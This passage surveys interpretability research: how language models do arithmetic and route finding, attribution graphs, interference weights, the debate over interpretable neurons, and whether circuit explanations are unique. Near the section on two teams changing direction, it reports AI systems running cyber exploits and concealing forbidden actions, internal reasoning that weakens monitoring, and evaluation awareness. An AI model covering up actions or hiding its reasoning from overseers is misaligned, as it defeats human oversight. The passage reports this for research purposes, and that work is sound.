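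Anthropic's researchers checked this by suppressing features in the model itself. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the same tens digit. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. So the two-path description only roughly predicts the effects of interventions.

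The "6 + 9" feature acts as an entry in a lookup table, and the model needs a step like this for a mathematical reason. A feature is active when the contributions from the two numbers add up to more than some threshold. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers, so their contributions have the same combined total, and the feature must be active for at least one of them. Those pairs add up to 4 and 6, so the feature can't detect only sums of 5. The model has to compute something in between, so the steps on each path have an order. That order makes the account closer to a procedure than an unordered bag of rules would be.

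When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation showed the same features as before, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds. Carrying may still matter when a model writes out its working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines that case using written four-digit sums. The experimenters change the carry into one column and keep the rest of the arithmetic fixed.

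The "6 + 9" lookup feature is also active in texts that contain no plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. The feature therefore works like a subroutine that the model can use wherever a prediction requires addition.

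### The same neurons in different tasks

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. The model represents the months as a circle, but it answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving round the circle.

To show this, the researchers took the part of the activations that holds the answer to a question about months and patched it into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114), and never gave a month. The method also shows that the model makes some errors because it adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month. For questions like "twenty months after October", which the model gets wrong, the same patching produced the correct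 sum, 30, in 63% of cases.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer. The neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on a dial with a particular number of marks, such as 2, 5 or 10. This brings the two earlier accounts closer together, because a neuron that is active when a sum leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5 can be seen both as a heuristic and as part of a five-mark dial. However, the dials may not fully explain how the model adds, because the researchers had to amplify them tenfold to steer its answers.

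In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared how three Llama models solve arithmetic problems written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the formats use one circuit in different states. The reuse of neurons is good evidence for that. The corrections are weaker evidence, because the copied activations come from a run that had already produced the right answer and may simply carry that answer over.

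### Searching for a route

Route finding has textbook methods too. Breadth-first search checks every place one step from the start, then every place two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one route to its end before going back to try another. In *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of either method in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1. Their prompt described rooms connected in a small tree, starting from a lobby, and asked whether a path led to a certain room. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, so any search had to happen inside the network.

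The researchers assumed that each layer might perform one step of the search. In each layer, they found the two rooms whose vectors were most similar and treated them as the connection the model was examining. They compared the sequence of connections with every order in which breadth-first or depth-first search could explore the tree, allowing gaps between matching steps. On average, the share of steps that matched in the right order was 0.18 for breadth-first search and 0.24 for depth-first search.

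The attention patterns looked more like a gradual narrowing. In 14 of the smaller model's 32 layers, the last token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to those on the wrong one, while the reverse was true in only 3 layers. Attention to the goal room peaked in layers 13 and 14. From layer 4 onwards, the representations changed smoothly between layers, with no jumps that might mark separate steps. The larger model gave similar results. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the models do not search exhaustively.

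That conclusion is plausible but tentative. One layer need not correspond to one step, and two rooms can have similar vectors for many reasons. The study also relies on correlations from a single small tree, without interventions to test whether the patterns affect the answer.

Transformers can run textbook search algorithms. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can run Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, if it writes out its steps, which number one fewer than the places on the map. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how transformers can implement and learn depth-first search. Neither result shows what Llama does when it has to answer without writing out steps.

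Eberle and colleagues present their study as an example of a research programme they call AlgEval. They want researchers to start with candidate algorithms and tasks for which the right steps are known, then test the candidates against a model's attention and representations. Researchers would also build a library of basic operations, such as copying a token or detecting a duplicate, and study how models combine them. Much circuit research instead starts with the components and looks for whatever they do. Eberle and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret data without expectations, so it is better to state them.

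The work on months supports them. Feucht and colleagues began with a specific candidate algorithm, movement round a circle, and learned something by ruling it out. But ruling out a candidate is informative mainly when another replaces it. The route-finding study rejected two methods and ended with a description of attention patterns, which is not a procedure anyone could run.

### Whether a bag of heuristics is an algorithm

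A bag of heuristics is an algorithm in the broad sense that Eberle and colleagues use, which covers any finite set of rules for turning inputs into outputs. Let hᵢ(a, b) be the activity of neuron i when the model adds a and b, and vᵢ(c) the amount by which one unit of that activity raises the score of answer c. Then

score(c) = Σᵢ hᵢ(a, b) × vᵢ(c)

and the model's answer is the c with the highest score. A full version would also include the neurons that only pass information to later neurons, but it would still be a fixed program. When Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use an algorithm, they mean a robust procedure that generalises, such as column addition. The real dispute is about how short the program is and how far it works beyond the numbers seen in training.

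The bag of heuristics is smaller than a table of every sum but larger than the procedure for column addition. A table for two numbers from 0 to 300 would hold 90,601 sums, and Nikankin and colleagues kept 3,200 neurons for addition, or about one for every 28 sums. Column addition needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. However, 3,200 is not the smallest number of neurons that would work, and the 28 neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* suggest that the core of the method may be much more compact.

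Column addition also works for numbers of any length, whereas a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to a ten-digit sum. The weaker models show signs of limited range. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right for numbers up to 99 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, but only 23% for numbers up to 300 in Nikankin and colleagues' tests. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction that improved accuracy. The Llama models scored 98% and 97% in the same two tests, so a model can add accurately across the larger range without a textbook procedure.

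It seems more reasonable to ask that an algorithm have a short description that is correct throughout a stated range than to ask that it work on numbers beyond those it was built for. The second requirement would also exclude the clock in the modular addition network, which handles exactly 113 numbers. The clock meets the first requirement, but nobody has yet written down a set of rules that does so for the language models.

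Heuristics can together form a correct method, so it also matters whether "heuristic" describes the parts or the whole. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies how models compare measurements, and defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. Neither path in Claude 3.5 Haiku implements addition by itself, but together they give the right answer whenever the estimate is close enough. The paper also cautions that describing a model in terms of heuristics does not uniquely identify its mechanism.

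The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models generally work through many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. They think trust in a model should depend mainly on whether it reliably uses sound circuitry and whether that circuitry controls the output. Good arithmetic neurons are of limited use if the wording of a question can keep the model from using them properly. Llama-3-8B, for example, got 96.9% of Naganna and colleagues' multiplication problems right when they were in Python, but only 65.3% when they were word problems.

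The lack of a carry may be due more to training than to limits on what transformers can learn. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication learns to represent the carry explicitly if the problems are suitably formatted. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics in large models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

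## Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The two-path account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 came from an attribution graph, which maps the steps from one prompt to one answer. Lindsey and colleagues drew similar graphs for many other prompts, including factual questions and requests for poems. The clearest read almost like short programs, with intermediate results that the researchers could name and change. Describing the model in general has proved much harder.

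### How to build an attribution graph

It is difficult to trace an answer through a language model directly, because many neurons seem to mix concepts and the effect of one neuron on another depends on the rest of the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trace the answer through a simplified copy of the model, in six steps:

1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
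2. They run the prompt through the original model and record how far the transcoder's outputs are from the real ones. These differences go into the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.
3. They copy the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) from the same run and treat them as constants. They do the same with the factors by which the model rescales its activations.
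4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the scores of possible answers.
5. They prune the graph by removing features and connections that contribute little.
6. They sort the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings, such as all the features for Texas.

The third step makes the fourth one easy. With attention frozen, the signal between two features passes only through fixed matrices, so its effect is linear. If feature s has activation a, it adds a × w to the input of feature t, where w is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t on this prompt. The input to t is the sum of these contributions, so the researchers can work out how much came from each source.

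The copy includes error nodes that make its output match the original's on this prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. The researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself.

### Two traced answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could instead have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

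Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model uses a two-step route alongside a shortcut that skips the state. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Meanwhile, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which favours capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin".

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

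They then traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, but some places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

The swap supports a two-line program: find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital. Changing the program's variable, the state, has the predicted effect. But the test is looser than an interchange intervention, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features instead of copying the activations exactly from another run. The program omits the shortcut. It also omits the contents of its two lookup tables, so nobody could use it to predict which capitals the model gets wrong.

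Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. During a test, Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values, so the direct effects within those layers must match the graph. In later layers, mechanisms missing from the graph can overwhelm the predicted effects, and some multi-step routes in the graph may not exist in the real model. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

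Given the opening line of a poem, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating one for "green" changed the model's choice of last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

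### Why a graph describes only one run

The error nodes, the attention patterns and the weights w between features all differ from prompt to prompt. Lindsey and colleagues had to build a second graph for the Oakland sentence and compare it with the first. A program would replace both graphs with one description with a variable for the city. The method doesn't produce such a description. A person has to propose one and check it on many prompts, as researchers did when they studied how the same model decides where to break a line.

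Freezing attention can also leave the most important part of a procedure unexplained. In the "Dursley" example, the induction head finds an earlier "D" and attends to the token after it. Choosing where to attend is most of the algorithm for copying, but an attribution graph would show that information about "urs" came from that position, not why the head attended there.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does, and the simplified diagrams depend on subjective choices about which features to group. They present their examples as existence proofs. The Dallas experiment is good evidence that the model can take the two steps internally, but it can't show how often the model does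 so.

### Reading the weights instead

A model's weights don't change between prompts, so a description based on them would apply to every prompt. Researchers can multiply the matrices along a path to get a virtual weight, which gives the direct effect of one feature on another in any context. But features in superposition overlap, so the multiplication produces a weight for every pair of features, including unrelated ones. Researchers call virtual weights that are useless or harmful to the model interference weights, and they first turned to single prompts to avoid them.

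Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. They replaced the MLP with 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of real weights.

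In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It exists because thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions.

To find such weights, Turner and colleagues used two measures. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. This is the more direct measure, but it takes a lot of computing. Effectiveness is cheaper and estimates how far the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse:

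effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and Varₚ is the variance of those numbers when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. A large weight can have little effect if it favours a token that was already very unlikely. For example, adding 3 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives about 0.00045, while adding 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.5 gives 0.125.

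The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The two most effective go to "T" and "E", in that order, and both are sensible continuations in capital letters.

Raw weights can also suggest the wrong explanation of a feature. One feature is strongly active only at line breaks, mostly in computer code. It depends on what attention brings from the surrounding code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it mostly inactive on those tokens. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which wrongly suggests that it depends on position. Information about position also reaches it through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Large weights are sometimes informative, though. For a feature that is active on Chinese text, the largest weights were among the most helpful.

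Many of the virtual weights can be removed with little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of the model's training. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has. Keeping only 1%, which is close to the original number, made the model much worse.

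A better way of choosing weights also seems unlikely to solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. An estimated 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights. This description of the model is general, but it fails the length criterion because it is longer than the weights it is meant to explain.

Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading general circuits. They suspect the units are wrong. For instance, the model might sort tokens into those that end words and those that begin them. One rule linking the two groups could then replace many weights between individual tokens.

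### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Learned features are an approximation, so attribution graphs need error nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using neurons instead. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though "managers" is the nearer noun. For each of four kinds of sentence, they ranked neurons by their contribution on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs.

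About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. Equally faithful circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because those comparisons measured the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. They closed the rest of the gap between neurons and learned features by estimating each neuron's contribution more efficiently.

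Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Small sets of neurons corresponded to steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Since a different model and different units gave a similar result, the Texas step is unlikely to be an artefact of Claude's transcoder. But they also freeze the attention patterns when they calculate contributions, and their circuits can change with the input. Using neurons removes the error nodes, but the result is still a trace of one run rather than a general procedure.

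### The dispute over whether networks are "already clean"

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes a much broader case for studying neurons. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

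He describes these figures as preliminary and warns against relying on the exact number, which depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it and on what they count as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also wrongly labelled some of the *Titanic* neuron's jobs as unrelated. These were often cases of predicting the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

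Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts developed through what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. If superposition had combined unrelated concepts, they would usually have no such link.

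His most controlled evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the original case for superposition. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He trained a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated things. This suggests that the old architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting neurons, at least in this model.

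Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He argued that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also worries that describing each neuron separately would not reveal what neurons do together. In Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

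Other critics were harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

Two papers in November tested parts of the argument. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI research agents to write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model distinguished passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is seldom related to the neuron's subject.

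In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token, then replaced the real values with the predictions. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible predictions of this kind could. Weak activations seem to matter much less, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their tests partly answer Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, because a description that predicts a neuron's activity is useful whether or not it counts as one meaning.

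Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

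### Why a readable neuron is not yet a readable procedure

None of this addresses Nanda's worry about combinations. A description of a neuron covers when it is active and perhaps what it adds to the output, but a procedure also has to specify how the neurons' contributions combine and in what order.

In the "ACETYLCHOLINE" example, Turner and colleagues split the model's prediction into three paths, none of which ranks "E" first. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. Someone who knew only each path's top token would not predict the right answer.

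The same problem arises in arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the neurons they studied, but the labels predicted the model's mistakes poorly. Labelling MLP neurons also leaves out attention, so it can't explain how a model locates the relevant earlier token.

Tigges and colleagues have started to study how neurons combine. They group a neuron's activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the others. A neuron with a single mode plays a similar role wherever it is active, which would make it a useful part of a general description. Researchers would still have to combine these neurons into a procedure that someone could run.

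### Two teams change direction

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from full reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the change at Google DeepMind on December 1, 2025. When choosing problems, the team now considers both how much they matter and whether its own skills give it an advantage. It measures progress with tasks that have a testable result, which guards against circuit diagrams that look convincing but are wrong. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and researchers can study it without a complete account of the model.

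Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He gives several reasons:

- Models do more of their reasoning internally, so people can't rely as much on reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
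- AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
- Developers need to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been hard, while tools that translate internal activity into text have progressed faster. Anthropic already uses these tools in its monitors, although they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. The team still does basic research on how models think, at several levels of abstraction.

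These reasons concern urgency and difficulty and don't show that full reverse engineering is impossible. The benefits would be large. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* suggests that people who fully understood a model could turn down the parts responsible for cheating or deception, explain its strange behaviour without guessing, and watch for deception while it runs. The essay treats this as uncertain and quotes a warning from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

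Partial understanding also has a weakness that better monitors may not remove, because a monitor built to detect known kinds of misbehaviour can miss a kind that nobody has thought of. The example of the pointed objects and the socks counts against Cammarata's optimism, but it also supports aiming for completeness, since ruling out a dangerous combination would require knowing how all the neurons interact. Gross and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to prove the accuracy of small networks and the unexplained parts of the weights weakened their guarantees.

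Cammarata argues that researchers should start with the network's mechanisms rather than a list of concepts to look for. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he accepts "deception" as a useful first frame, but expects deceptive behaviour to have building blocks that nobody will discover without looking inside the network. He also thinks the whole network may be easier to understand than the parts people care about most. Every explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. AI agents can now run many of the experiments, so labour is less of an obstacle than when a single circuit took researchers months.

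He says this approach could be most of what the field needs, possibly in the near term, though he calls this highly speculative. But his claim that understanding builds on itself can be tested. If he is right, each new circuit in a model should take less work to explain than the one before.

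## One network, several algorithms: the problem of uniqueness

Researchers who explain part of a network usually propose one description and test whether it holds. They seldom check whether a different description would pass the same tests. An argument against treating such tests as proof goes as follows:

1. A network implements an algorithm if some mapping between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables passes the intervention tests.
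2. For many networks, mappings to several different algorithms pass.
3. So passing the tests does not show which of these algorithms the network runs.

The first premise is the standard set by causal abstraction, which requires matching changes to the algorithm and the network to have the same effect on the output. Since the conclusion follows from the premises, a critic has to either deny that the algorithms that pass really differ or ask for more than a mapping. If a network adds three digits, a badly chosen swap could not show which two it added first, but a better one could. The argument is about cases where the result of every swap fits more than one algorithm.

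### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a logic function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only A is true or only B is. The two methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ.

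The researchers searched for explanations in two orders. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for a logic gate to describe each neuron in these circuits, and often found several. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", but "and" if only activations above 1.5 count. Each circuit had about 536 consistent labelings on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

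The algorithm-first search starts with a procedure and looks for a place in the network that could be running it. Méloux and colleagues mapped the intermediate values of the two methods above to groups of neurons in different ways, and tested each mapping with interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings that passed every test, including some for each method.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The problem also arose outside logic functions, as the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten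 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits.

However, these totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ. For a second XOR network, the paper lists the 4 formulas out of 56 that passed the algorithm-first search, and all four are versions of "at least one but not both". Two use the same neurons and differ only in which activations they call "true", so one formula has a neuron compute "both" where the other has it compute "not both". The other two add a redundant step. The network also has two neurons that compute "or", and the mapping can use either one. The interventions therefore ruled out 52 formulas and left what is arguably a single algorithm.

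The circuit-first search found 114,230 interpretations of that network. It is more permissive because it checks only that the labels are consistent with the neurons' activations, without swapping any. The first network is still ambiguous, since it passed every swap for two methods with different intermediate values.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

The mappings in the XOR experiment assign whole neurons to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a mapping can first transform each layer's activations by any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that a network then matches every algorithm for its task, provided that five conditions hold:

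1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network gets the task right on every input.

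Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for language models. They show that the second condition almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The third may fail in theory, though in practice language models seem able to produce every output. The fifth restricts "every algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network.

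The proof works because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations in every layer. From that pattern, the mapping can recover the input and calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm, so the mapping itself performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to describe. It puts the value in one coordinate and keeps the information about the input in the others. After a researcher swaps in the value from another run, the mapping converts the combination back into activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

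The researchers then trained mappings of this kind on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task of choosing the right name in a sentence. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving something away is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other name. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

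This result goes beyond the theorem, because untrained models do not meet its fifth condition. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. Since the untrained model had no procedure for the task, the mapping must have supplied one.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues also studied a small network trained to compare two pairs of shapes. One candidate algorithm copies the first shape and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping they trained, probably because the mappings were not powerful enough.

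### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. In 1988, Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the construction. A rock's exact physical state never repeats, so its states in the seven successive minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 can be named s1 to s7. If A means "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B means "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as a machine that alternates between states A and B does. John Searle similarly claimed, as the philosopher Oron Shagrir recounts, that the wall behind him implements the WordStar word processor.

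Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping fits only one run. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go from A to B whenever it was in A, even if the weather had been different. It would also have to obey the machine's rules for states it never entered.

Chalmers then concedes that these requirements are still too weak for machines that take no input, because any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is put can meet them for every such machine. He therefore turns to machines whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the causal relations between the parts must hold for every combination of states and inputs, including those that never occur.

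Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open physical system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. This may matter for theories of the mind, but it matters less for interpretability, where researchers want to know what a network would do on inputs they have not tried.

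The theorem about neural networks is harder to dismiss than the rock. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call it an even stronger triviality argument because its mappings do respect causes and counterfactuals. The network responds as the algorithm predicts on every input and to every swap. Chalmers's requirement therefore rules out the rock, but it does not make a network's algorithm unique if any mapping is allowed.

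An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why such a mapping can seem like cheating. In the task with two pairs of shapes, a circuit might store only the final answer and whether the first pair matches. Those two values determine whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "no", the second pair doesn't match. A reversible relabelling therefore turns this circuit into the natural algorithm, which checks each pair separately. But to change only the variable for the first pair, a researcher has to set the stored value and also rewrite the rule that produces the final answer.

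### Simple mappings and short descriptions

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, so that untrained models no longer closely match the algorithm. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings roughly followed the model's performance on the task and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues find this reply appealing but say that they cannot justify it formally. A linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. Some networks also store information in ways that a linear mapping would miss. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and the vector's order of magnitude encodes the position. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal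 variable non-linearly, so linear mappings are a sensible default for now.

But this restriction doesn't solve the XOR problem, because the mappings there were already simple. They needed only a choice of neurons and cut-offs for their activations.

Preferring the shortest description helps more with XOR, because it would eliminate the two formulas with a redundant step. It also counts against complicated mappings, as long as the description's length includes the mapping. An algorithm with one variable is not a short description of a network if connecting the two takes an eight-layer neural network.

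Méloux and colleagues doubt that brevity is enough to choose between explanations. They ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation for having one extra node, and report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Training may also produce a procedure that isn't the shortest. The clock and the pizza are both short descriptions of modular addition, and researchers had to look at the errors of damaged networks to see which one each network used. Geiger and colleagues partly defend brevity. They argue that systems that learn to generalise tend to find compressible solutions, so a simple algorithm is a good first guess at what they have learned. That guess still has to be tested against rival explanations.

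### New inputs and further interventions

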